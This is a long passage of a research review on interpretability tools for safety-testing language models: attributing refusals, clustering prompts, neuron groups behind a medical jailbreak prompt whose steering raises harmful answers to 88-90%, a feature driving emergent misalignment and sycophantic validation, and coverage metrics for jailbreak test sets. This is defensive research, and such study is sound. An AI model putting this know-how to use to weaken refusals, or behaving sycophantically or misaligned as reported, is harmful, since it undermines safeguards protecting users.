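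Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used a similar target in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* to find the parts of three models involved in refusal. They measured the difference in raw scores between the most probable refusal and compliance tokens. They warn that an attribution can have the wrong sign, so that a component that suppresses refusal appears to promote it. To tell whether an answer was a refusal, they also had to remove the written reasoning that some models produced.

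The choice of refusal opening also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the token "I" alone is not specific to refusals, and reports separate log-probabilities for the first token, the opening and the full sentence. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses "I can't" as its target for Llama 3.2 3B, which began about 88% of its refusals this way. On a balanced sample, however, a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only about 76% of the time.

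Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide some evidence in *C-ΔΘ* on whether groups based on refusal would follow harm categories. They compared how Llama 3.1 8B processed harmful prompts when these were followed by refusal openings and when they were followed by compliance openings. For each of five harm categories, they selected the 20% of MLP output components with the largest attributions. Pairs of categories shared about 73% of their selected components on average, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

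This suggests that the model refuses different kinds of harm in largely the same way, so clusters of refusal attributions might mix prompts from different categories. Some of the overlap may come from using the same openings in every category. Kasliwal and colleagues also averaged over the prompts in each category, which would hide any smaller groups within it.

#### A possible procedure for safety prompts

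The following procedure combines these ideas. It is a construction and not a published result.

1. Collect harmful prompts, including both those the model refuses and those it answers. Quanta discovery and the circuit pipeline keep only confident, correct predictions, but a safety tester needs the failures.
2. Calculate the target at the start of the final answer, after any written reasoning, and average it over several pairs of openings.
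3. Attribute the target to SAE or transcoder features. Add up each feature's attributions over all the tokens in the prompt, then scale the vector to a length of one so that long prompts don't dominate.
4. Subtract the average vector for all prompts. This removes what they have in common, while a property found in only forty of 1,000 prompts loses just 4% of its strength.
5. Cluster the vectors with an algorithm that can leave some prompts ungrouped.
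6. Switch off each cluster's main features and measure the target again, because the attributions may be wrong.

The target covers only the start of an answer. A model can begin with "I can't recommend this" and then help, or begin with "Sure" and give safe advice. It can also start safely and become unsafe several paragraphs later. To study these cases, a tester could compare the log-probabilities of a full unsafe answer and a full safe one. But the answers would differ in length and format from prompt to prompt, so the clusters might again reflect format.

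## Why can prompts or answers that mean the same be processed differently?

A model processes the exact tokens it receives, so two prompts with the same meaning can produce different activations. Different internal computations can also lead to the same answer, so two answers with the same meaning can depend on different features of the prompt. This is the strongest reason to expect groups based on a model's internal computation to differ from groups based on text embeddings, which are designed to place items with similar meanings together.

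*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a small example in which researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B the same counting instruction worded in five ways. The right answer was 10. They also read the leading number in the residual stream just before layer 26, near the end of the network.

| Wording | Number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
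| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

With the original wording, the model had the right number at that point and still answered wrongly. "How many" and "tally" both led to the right answer, but from different numbers. A text embedding would probably put all five instructions close together.

Liu and Chu (2026) studied this more generally in 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and measured the distance between the resulting activations. When this distance is small, an answer's log-probability changes by at most about the length of its gradient times the distance. For example, if the gradient had a length of 0.02, a distance of 70 would allow a change of 1.4, or about a fourfold change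 in probability.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. The contrast is less clear because they scaled only the classifier's vectors to a length of one before comparing them. A distance of 70 would be impossible between vectors of that length. Activations in language models tend to get larger from layer to layer, so some of the growth in distance may come from their size rather than their direction. Still, when they used steering to remove the gap at one layer, the model's output depended less on the wording.

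They also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next-token scores than the question did, so clustering might group prompts by template rather than by question. In the 4-billion-parameter model, typing errors moved the activations further than replacing words with synonyms did, so a misspelled request could end up further from the original than a paraphrase.

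A single feature sometimes accounts for part of the difference. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Google's MedGemma 4B that distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about whether it can be excluded. In one case where rephrasing changed the answer, patching this feature recovered 28% of the shift between "yes" and "no", compared with 8% for control features.

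### Grouping answers by meaning and attribution

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, grouped a model's answers by what they say and by the features that favour them. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 500 different answers to one question, each up to 20 tokens long. Weight each answer by its average probability per token, so that likelier answers count for more.
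2. Give each answer a text embedding, with the question as context.
3. Give each answer an attribution vector. It records how much each transcoder feature in the question contributes to the scores of the answer's tokens, on average.
4. Cluster the answers using both vectors.

The last step looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

L = H + β[γD₁ + (1 − γ)D₂]

- H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many groups. It is 0 for one group, 0.69 for two equal groups and 1.39 for four.
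- D₁ is the text error, the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the mean embedding of its group.
- D₂ is the attribution error, the average absolute distance between an answer's attribution vector and the median of its group. Medians are less sensitive than means to a few extreme values.
- β sets how much errors matter compared with the number of groups. Raising it produces more, smaller groups.
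- γ sets the balance between the two errors. At 1 only the text counts, and at 0 only the attributions.

Suppose there are four equally likely answers, one for each combination of two meanings and two attribution patterns, with each meaning and each pattern coded as 0 or 1. The table gives L for four ways of grouping the answers.

| Grouping | β = 4, γ = 0.5 | β = 4, γ = 0.9 | β = 10, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
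| One group | 1.50 | 1.10 | 3.75 |
| Two groups, by meaning | 1.69 | **0.89** | 3.19 |
| Two groups, by attribution | **1.19** | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| Four groups | 1.39 | 1.39 | **1.39** |

The algorithm starts with all the answers in one group. It splits a group when the fall in error outweighs the rise in entropy, and removes one when the fall in entropy outweighs the rise in error. The user chooses β, which largely determines the number of groups, instead of setting that number directly. The algorithm can stop at a grouping that isn't the best one.

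#### How different are the two views?

Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 8B with 300 questions from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. A grouping that fit the text embeddings well could fit the attributions poorly, and vice versa. In one setting, they ran k-means separately on the embeddings and the attributions, matching the entropy of the two results. The text groups had 43% more attribution error than the attribution groups, which had about 38% more text error. This is good evidence that the groupings differ, at least for answers to a single question.

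The joint method had the lowest mixed error in 94% of the settings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method minimises that error directly and k-means doesn't. In one setting, the joint method put almost all the answers in one group and had an attribution error of 18.85, while k-means on attributions used several groups and had an error of 45.08. Dividing answers into groups can't increase their distance from the best possible centres, so k-means's higher error must come from how the centres or errors were calculated. This is probably because k-means uses means as centres, while the attribution error is lower with medians.

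The two errors also differ greatly in size. With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, the joint method's text error was 0.18 and its attribution error was 9.15, so the supposedly equal balance mostly reflected attribution error. On Gemma 3 4B, k-means on attributions alone had a lower mixed error than the joint method in four of nine settings.

The method can group answers by style even when their meanings differ. For a question about who sang a particular song, the three largest-scale groups were answers naming a solo artist with the song title in bold, answers naming a band with extra details, and answers with little formatting. The artists named varied widely within each group. Kim and colleagues similarly found that gradients reflect the format of an answer more than the task.

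#### Do the groups have causes in common?

Steering, which means strengthening or weakening chosen features, is a better test of whether the answers in a group share a cause. For each group, Cho and colleagues took the answer nearest the centre and steered the five or ten features with the largest attributions. They then measured how the scores of other answers in the group changed. Stronger steering should raise these scores if the cause is shared.

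The rank correlation between steering strength and the change in score was 0.20 to 0.35 across nine settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when the features came from a random answer in the same group, and −0.13 to 0.05 for groups based on text embeddings alone. The features behind one answer therefore did little to promote other answers with a similar meaning, as one would expect if those answers had different causes.

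The result didn't carry over well to MMLU, a set of exam questions. On Qwen3 8B, the correlations were close to zero for all three methods. On Qwen3 4B they were 0.31 to 0.52, but a random answer from the group worked almost as well, so finding the centre of the group added little.

The method sorts answers to one question at a time, and none of the questions were safety tests. A tester could use it unchanged to check whether a model's unsafe answers to one prompt fall into several groups with different causes. To sort prompts, the tester would first have to add up each feature's attributions over all the tokens, because the method's vectors have separate entries for each position in the question.

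### One medical prompt in 150 versions

The effect of wording is more striking for one harmful prompt, in which a hurried user complains about earlier advice and asks for help with leftover medicine. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes responds with dangerous advice. The researchers who found the prompt through an automated search also tested more than 150 variants with similar meanings, and the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 88.5%. A harm taxonomy would put every variant in the same category, and a text embedding would probably put most of them in the same cluster.

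Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used these variants to look for the neurons responsible. ADAG is an automated version of the kind of analysis that Arora and others had done by hand for the question about Dallas. It groups neurons as follows:

1. For each prompt, attribute the five highest next-token scores to the model's MLP neurons, and keep the neurons whose attribution passes a threshold.
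2. Give each neuron two profiles. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the five scores.
3. Compare each pair of neurons on both profiles using cosine similarity, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean.
4. Average these similarities over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then run spectral clustering. The user chooses the number of groups.

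The harmonic mean is low if either similarity is low. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (0.9) but have very different effects on the output (0.1). The ordinary mean is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes the words that the other suppresses, the harmonic mean is zero. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group, so their effects don't cancel out when the group is steered. On questions about state capitals, k-means on the same profiles produced groups in which 10.3% of the pairs had entirely opposite effects, compared with 0.0% for ADAG's method.

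#### Scoring the descriptions

ADAG also describes each group in words, once for the input it responds to and once for the output it promotes. One language model writes several candidate descriptions. A second model, given only a description, predicts the group's attribution scores on a set of texts. ADAG keeps the description whose predicted scores correlate best with the actual ones.

Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups put together by hand. The model's descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. But the model had 20 attempts at each description, and for outputs it also predicted the scores. As the medical prompt showed, a label can also score highly without describing what happens when someone steers the group.

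#### Switching groups off and doubling them

The researchers sorted the neurons from all the variants into 20 groups. Then, on the base prompt, they either silenced one group or doubled its activations, sampling 50 answers each time. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful. The earlier researchers had reported 5.5% for the same prompt, but they used a different judge.

| Neuron group | Harmful when silenced | Harmful when doubled |
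|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| Group responding to a scornful word about earlier advice | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |
| "Advice safety refusal" | 46% | 42% |

The first two groups contain only 13 and 23 neurons but have large effects in opposite directions. Silencing the first also made 21% of the answers incoherent, and doubling the second made 13% incoherent, compared with 5% without steering. Some of the answers the judge counted as harmful were therefore probably garbled.

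The last three labels are misleading. Silencing a group called "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and doubling the "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled their rate, the opposite of what the names imply.

Smaller changes are hard to interpret because, for 10 of the 20 groups, silencing and doubling both raised the rate of harmful answers. Disturbing the model in almost any way may weaken its refusals, or the 28% may have been low by chance, since its standard error is about six percentage points. Neither could explain a rise to 88% or 90%.

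Across the prompt variants, the attack success rate also correlated with the neurons' attribution, at −0.70 for the "pills safety redirect" group and 0.71 for the scornful-word group. Variants that mean much the same thing therefore succeed or fail partly according to how strongly they involve these neurons. But correlation alone does not reliably show what a group causes. The "advice safety refusal" group had the highest correlation, 0.74, yet harmful answers became more common both when the researchers silenced it and when they doubled it.

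A simpler method might have found the same pattern. Each of the two most effective groups responds mainly to one word, so a tester could have deleted or replaced one word at a time and compared the success rates. Arora and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons predicted success better than the presence of those words did.

ADAG sorts neurons, but its results could also be used to sort prompts. Each prompt has an attribution for each of the 20 neuron groups, and a tester could cluster the prompts by these 20 numbers. To be useful for a safety test, the groups would have to come from many different harmful requests, since groups built from one medical prompt may have little to do with fraud or weapons.

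### One feature behind two kinds of bad answer

A model can also give both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, because it samples tokens partly at random. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used such pairs to find the features that favour the bad answer.

The activations on the prompt are identical for both answers, so they can't distinguish between them. The gradients can, because each answer has its own loss. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

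−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. Suppose the feature is 2.0 above its average. If g · d is −0.5 for the bad answer and −0.1 for the good one, the attributions are 1.0 and 0.2. The difference of 0.8 estimates how much the feature favours the bad answer over the good one. The researchers averaged such differences over tokens and prompts and kept the 100 features with the largest values.

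They applied this to two models, using 35 pairs of answers for one and 148 for the other. Training on inaccurate health information had made the first model misaligned on many other subjects, and the second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For both models, steering showed that more of the 100 features chosen by attribution affected the bad behaviour, and with a larger average effect, than features chosen by comparing activations in the misaligned model with those in an aligned one. This is direct evidence that attributions can be better than activations at finding causes, although the two methods also used different comparisons.

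In both studies, steering with the same feature had the largest effect of any feature tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called this feature "provocative" because it was most active on heated political writing. A harm taxonomy would probably list misalignment and undesirable validation separately, whereas sorting by internal computation ought to reveal connections like this one. However, steering with the feature also made the model's language aggressive and often violent, and the judge may have counted some answers as misaligned for that reason.

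The method starts with answers already labelled good or bad, and it ranks features but doesn't group prompts. A tester could adapt it by clustering the per-prompt differences instead of averaging them. Every prompt would need at least one safe and one unsafe answer, which would exclude prompts on which the model always fails.

### Sorting the prompts themselves

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) clustered prompts by attribution, using four simple tasks such as addition and remembering which object is in which box. They first checked whether different versions of a task use the same circuit, here meaning a small set of connections between the model's components. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

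In a comparison of 136 pairs of versions of the same task across three models, both versions' circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, when Qwen2.5 7B had to recall the first object in a list, its circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93, but this fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The versions don't always mean the same thing. Some differ only in syntax, such as active and passive sentences, while others add a person or another number.

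An average over prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in an equal mixture of addition and box questions, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It worked on both tasks because it included connections from each task's own circuit, not because the tasks shared a mechanism. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes.

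To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues computed a vector of attributions for the model's connections on each prompt. They kept the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the total attribution and recorded only which connections were in it. They then reduced these records to 20 dimensions with PCA and clustered them with k-means, which separated prompts from different tasks perfectly.

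Within a task, clustering worked well only when the mechanisms were very different. In the seven pairs where neither version's circuit worked on the other version, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. New circuits built from the clusters clearly matched the two versions in four of these pairs, while circuits built from random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently better than random groups. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of versions, which a safety tester wouldn't know.

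There is evidence that rewording a prompt often changes a model's computation very little. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 7B's circuits for two wordings of an instruction to rate how well one sentence follows from another. The circuits shared 74.9% of their connections. Two circuits from different halves of the same data shared only 65–70%, so the new wording made no more difference than a new sample of examples. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for several paraphrases of one query, each limited to 500 connections, and found 66 connections in all of them. This suggests a common core, though most of each circuit lay outside it.

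A tester who finds two paraphrases in different clusters should therefore check how many prompts change clusters when the prompts are resampled. If resampling moves as many prompts as rewording does, the tester can't attribute the separation to the wording.

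## Can a model's internals show what a test set leaves out?

A model's internals can show some of what a test set leaves out. A tester can list the features inside a model and see which ones the test set leaves inactive, and researchers have found omissions in well-known benchmarks this way. But a model has no features for harms it has never learned about, and a list built from prompts in human harm categories mostly reproduces those categories.

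Coverage can show what a test set leaves out because it compares the prompts with a list of the model's features that doesn't depend on those prompts. If a model has 100 relevant features and the prompts activate 80, coverage is 80%, and the 20 inactive features are candidates for new tests. Clustering can't show these gaps because it only sorts the prompts a tester already has.

### Neuron coverage

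The idea comes from software testing, where programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. An error in a line that no test runs could go unnoticed. DeepXplore (2017), which introduced a testing tool for neural networks, applied the idea by counting neurons instead of lines. It treated a neuron as covered if its activation passed a threshold on at least one test input.

Suppose a network has four neurons, and a neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above 0.5. One input gives the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0) and another gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). Together they cover the first three neurons, so neuron coverage is 75%. A third input increases coverage only if it activates the fourth neuron.

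Some later criteria divide each neuron's normal range of activation into intervals and count the intervals that the tests reach. Others count the neurons that have been among the most active in their layer, or the clusters that a layer's activations form.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, narrowed the criteria to five that are practical for such large networks. They ruled out those that need each neuron's normal range over the training data, because storing the activations for 8,000 queries, only 0.0002% of that data, took 5.2 terabytes. They also ruled out a criterion based on causal links between neurons, which took hundreds of times longer to compute than neuron coverage.

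They also checked whether activations contain the right kind of information. They gave Llama 2 7B four sets of 200 queries: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests, and harmful requests followed by a string from an automated attack. According to *Cluster Analysis Experiment*, the study's online supplement, they took the activations at the last token, normalised them, reduced them with PCA and ran k-means. In an early layer, the harmful requests with and without attack strings shared a cluster. By the last layer, these two sets had separated, while the paraphrases stayed with the original questions throughout.

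These three final clusters match the behaviours the queries were meant to produce: answering, refusing and giving harmful help. But attack strings look nothing like ordinary text, so the model may have separated the strings rather than the behaviours. Comparing attack strings that worked with similar ones that failed would be a better test.

Coverage can also rise simply because an input is new. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They made small changes to inputs and found that the changed inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than those the models still handled correctly.

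The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Coverage rose as inputs became more widely spread in 26 of 33 setups, and as categories became more evenly balanced in 30. High coverage is therefore a reasonable sign that a test set is varied, but it doesn't reliably indicate that the set will find failures. Using coverage to guide the writing of new inputs increased the number of error-causing inputs by less than 5%.

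### Features that a benchmark leaves inactive

A tester who learns that neuron 2,417 is inactive still doesn't know what kind of prompt to write. SAE features are more useful because they have verbal labels. Competency Gaps, a method from Bohacek and colleagues, gives each feature one score for how well a benchmark covers it and another for how well the model performs when the feature is active.

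The coverage score for a feature f is

C(f) = Σᵢ aᵢ(f) / average over all features g of Σᵢ aᵢ(g)

Here aᵢ(f) is the feature's activation on item i, averaged over the item's tokens so that long questions don't count for more. The numerator is the feature's total activation over the benchmark, and the denominator is the average of these totals across all features. If three features have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. For a group of benchmarks, the method averages each feature's scores so that each benchmark counts equally.

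Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They found 314 features, about 1% of the total, that were missing from all ten. One was for the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and another was for regulatory compliance. A feature for keeping professional boundaries in role play was among those with the lowest coverage. The features with the highest coverage included those for English football and the start of a new conversation.

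All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, but a missing feature isn't necessarily a fault. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover football. The researchers therefore used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the missing features each benchmark ought to cover. One was a feature for instructions on how someone should behave, which was missing from a benchmark on social reasoning. This step reintroduces the kind of judgement that goes into a human taxonomy, because a person or a model has to decide which omissions matter.

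The most convincing results are omissions that anyone can confirm by reading the benchmark. In MMLU, the features for Cuba and military conflict were almost never active together, and the same was true of those for the Middle East and historical events. Bohacek and colleagues suspected that MMLU had no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. SWE-Bench had very low coverage of the features for compilation and computer security. Its programming tasks come from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

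The method found the gaps in MMLU without a syllabus, though a history teacher with one could have found them too. A person still had to identify the historical event from a pair of features, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of features has hundreds of millions of pairs.

Some of the 314 features may be missing because, for these ten benchmarks, the method uses only the questions and not the model's answers. A feature for the assistant explaining its limitations, for example, is probably most active while the assistant is explaining them. The researchers included answers when they studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models, but a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered. Leaving out the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

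#### Features or clusters?

A tester could measure coverage by clusters of features instead of individual features, but this can hide gaps. If the features for explosives and poisons belong to the same cluster, a test set with prompts about explosives and none about poisons would still cover that cluster, and the coverage measure would not show that poisons were missing.

*Less is Enough* (2026) makes this argument formally. It compares a generated dataset with a reference dataset to find relevant SAE features that are active only in the reference. Counting clusters gives the wrong answer whenever a cluster is covered but one of its features isn't. Because the proof defines coverage in terms of SAE features, it shows that clusters are an imperfect substitute for features but doesn't establish whether features are the right thing to count.

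### Features that go with wrong answers

Competency Gaps calculates performance as a weighted average:

P(f) = Σᵢ mᵢ aᵢ(f) / Σᵢ aᵢ(f)

The new term, mᵢ, is the model's score on item i, from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three items, and the model scores 0, 1 and 1. The feature's performance score is

(0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

The plain average of the model's scores is 0.67. The weighted average is much lower because the model failed on the one item where the feature was strongly active.

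Only the relative activations matter in this formula. Activations of 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001 would also give 0.2, even though the feature was barely active on any item. So a feature with very low coverage can get an alarming performance score based on very little evidence. Bohacek and colleagues guarded against this for three of the other models they studied by choosing their examples from features that were active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 items.

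In Llama, the features with the best scores concerned programming, handling data and promising to help. Those with the worst scores included politely declining inappropriate requests, keeping professional boundaries, periods of time, palindromes and addition. Bohacek and colleagues connect the low scores for declining requests and keeping boundaries with sycophancy, since features for pleasing the user scored higher than features for disappointing the user.

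#### Is Llama bad at refusing?

The benchmarks' scoring rules could have produced the low scores for declining requests, so these scores may not be a safety finding. Two of the ten benchmarks test factual accuracy, two mathematics, four reasoning and two social bias. None gives credit for declining a harmful request, so a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer.

In the worked example, suppose the feature is for declining requests and the first item touches on a sensitive subject. The model declines to answer and gets no credit, so the feature scores 0.2. If the benchmark gave full credit for declining, the feature would score 1.0, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

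The explanation holds only if Llama refused some of the questions, and the performance scores don't show whether it did. These features may also have been active mainly on the hardest questions. Bohacek and colleagues think training models to follow instructions is partly responsible, and that developers may neglect abilities that benchmarks don't reward. They single out MMLU for rewarding factual recall more than knowing when to refuse.

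Applying the same formula to SORRY-Bench, where refusing counts as a success, would be a fairer test. A low score there would mean that the feature for declining was active on requests the model helped with. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2, which often represented requests as harmful without refusing them.

#### A test with two names

Qwen3 4B scored low when a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" was active, so Bohacek and colleagues followed up with a logic problem about two people. They ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in 80% of the runs without names and 30% of the runs with them.

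This is a much better check than reading more labels, because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. But it used one problem and 20 runs, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. It also had no version with English names, so it's hard to tell whether the model has trouble with foreign names or with names in general.

#### How many gaps are too many?

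Competency Gaps also compares its method with two other tools for finding weaknesses, garak and AutoDetect. Garak is a collection of ready-made probes, while AutoDetect uses language models to write test questions and adapt them to the tested model's mistakes. The method recovered all three weaknesses that garak found in Llama and 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect found.

These recovery rates are less impressive because Competency Gaps flagged nearly every category, and a method that flags everything will recover every weakness. It flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories, including all 73 in which AutoDetect had found no weakness. For Gemma 2 2B, it flagged all 116.

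Outside AutoDetect's categories, the method flagged more than 8,000 features in Llama and more than 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 in Gemma's dictionary. That is too many to write and run careful tests for. Bohacek and colleagues used another model to filter and group the features and built a website for exploring them, so they evidently expect people to treat the output as a starting point.

#### Are the scores stable?

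The researchers repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of each benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage, so the results don't depend on a handful of questions. However, all 100 runs used the same SAE, and a retrained SAE might have different features.

In another test, removing the 100 items most closely associated with the worst features raised the median performance score by 1.3%. Removing those associated with the best features lowered it by 0.6%. We would expect these changes from removing low-scoring or high-scoring items, so they aren't much evidence that the features are meaningful.

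They also analysed Llama's results using the activations and SAE of a different model, Gemma 2 2B. The scores had similar distributions and many of the same themes came up, although individual features didn't match exactly. For example, a Llama feature for explaining how long something takes corresponded to a broader Gemma feature for dates and sequences of numbers.

Bohacek and colleagues count this as a strength because the method can then be used on a model that has no SAE of its own. But it also weakens the argument for using a model's internals. They had rejected text embeddings partly because an embedding isn't tied to the model being tested, and Gemma's features aren't tied to Llama either. If both sets of features lead to similar conclusions, the conclusions may reflect the questions more than Llama's computation. Running the same analysis with a text embedding would show how much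 the internals add.

#### What the model doesn't know

This kind of analysis can't reveal a concept that the model lacks. If criminals invent a new type of scam after a model's training ends, the model has no feature for it, so the scam can't appear on a list of inactive features. Without that feature, the model doesn't detect the fraud, so it may well help with the scam. A person who has heard of the scam could add it to a harm taxonomy.

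The SAE adds a blind spot of its own, since a model might represent something important that no feature in the dictionary captures.

### Coverage along safety directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start from a different complaint about neuron coverage, which is that most neurons have nothing to do with safety. Their method measures coverage only along directions in which the activations of harmful prompts differ. It has six steps:

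1. Choose 100 harmful prompts from a benchmark, balanced across its categories. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, this means two or three prompts from each.
2. Record the model's activations on these calibration prompts at four middle layers. The remaining steps are done separately for each layer, and the final scores are averaged.
3. Subtract the average activation and use PCA to find the 64 directions, or components, along which the prompts vary most.
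4. Score any new prompt on each component by subtracting the same average from its activations and projecting the result onto the component.
5. Run k-means on the calibration prompts' scores to get 32 clusters.
6. Calculate six coverage criteria for the test set.

For the fourth step, suppose a prompt's activations are (4, 2), the average is (1, 1) and the component is (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (3, 1), so the score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.

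Each criterion is a share of a fixed total:

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Components on which at least one prompt scores above 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Components that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Intervals that the prompts reach when each component's range is divided into ten |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that are the nearest cluster for at least one prompt |
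| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of components on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 on both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one prompt more than 8.0 from the centre |

The first three are adapted from criteria for neurons. The other three are meant to reward unusual combinations, because attacks often mix several themes.

With only 100 prompts, the 32 clusters average about three prompts each. PCA can find at most 99 components in 100 prompts, so the weaker of the 64 components may describe the quirks of a few prompts.

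The calibration prompts are also all harmful. The third step subtracts their average, which removes whatever they have in common. Only the differences between harmful prompts remain, and these could easily be differences in subject or wording. Calling them "safety directions" may therefore overstate what they represent.

#### Four kinds of extra prompt

Wei and colleagues wanted coverage to rise when successful attacks were added to a test set, but not when paraphrases or harmless prompts were added. To test this, they took a set of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and added the same number of extra prompts of four different kinds. The table shows the average increase in coverage across Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The neuron column averages the results for the five criteria that Zhou and colleagues had found practical.

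| Prompts added | RACC, all six criteria | RACC, safety feature coverage only | Neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 5.82% | 5.18% | 8.75% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 0.58% | 7.77% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 0.00% | 21.56% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 5.01% | 9.60% |

Harmless prompts raised RACC's average by only 0.76%, but they raised the average for the neuron criteria by 21.56%, more than any harmful prompts did. A tester who relied on the neuron criteria could therefore improve a safety test's score by adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes.

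A second problem with the 21.56% increase is that nearly all of it came from four of the five criteria, especially those that track the most active neurons. The fifth, the original neuron coverage from 2017, rose by just 0.56%. The starting set had already activated 99% of the neurons, so this measure had little room to rise, whichever prompts were added.

RACC had the same ceiling problem in Qwen, where the starting set already covered 99% of the components and nearly all the pairs. The thresholds of 5.0 and 2.5 were probably too low for that model. Wei and colleagues describe a version of RACC that sets its thresholds from the calibration prompts, but they report its results only for Vicuna.

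#### Does coverage reward successful attacks?

Safety feature coverage, the simplest of the six criteria, did not meet the third aim, because it rose slightly less with successful attacks (5.01%) than with ordinary harmful prompts (5.18%). The difference comes entirely from Vicuna, where the increases were 4.59% and 9.51%. In the other two models, successful attacks raised coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts did.

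Vicuna's results are inconsistent across experiments. Across all six criteria, attacks and ordinary prompts raised its coverage almost equally, by 7.63% and 7.62%. In an experiment that varied the size of the calibration set, attacks raised coverage by 10.20% and ordinary prompts by 5.76% at the usual size of 100 prompts. But in an experiment that varied the thresholds and other settings, at the default values attacks raised coverage less than ordinary prompts did on five of the six criteria. Wei and colleagues write that attacks consistently raised coverage more in that experiment, but their figures contradict this.

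The same reversal appeared in the settings experiment on ORBench, a larger set of harmful prompts in ten categories. But in the main ORBench test, attacks clearly led on average across the three models (17.89% against 11.02%). Most likely, successful attacks often add more coverage, but the particular prompts drawn for a test can matter just as much.

#### Harmless prompts on harmful subjects

The harmless prompts in these tests came from Alpaca, so their subject matter alone was enough to distinguish them from the harmful ones. A much harder test would use harmless questions about weapons or hacking, each matched to a harmful one, as in Park and colleagues' pairs.

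Some results suggest that RACC would struggle with such questions. Wei and colleagues looked for the prompt that added most to each criterion on ORBench. For pairwise coverage, the top prompt was a question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 components, covering 276 pairs. For cluster boundary coverage, the top prompt was a request to describe a satisfying solo sexual experience. ORBench lists both prompts as harmful, but neither asks for anything obviously dangerous. They seem to have scored well because of their subjects.

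#### Choosing which prompts to run

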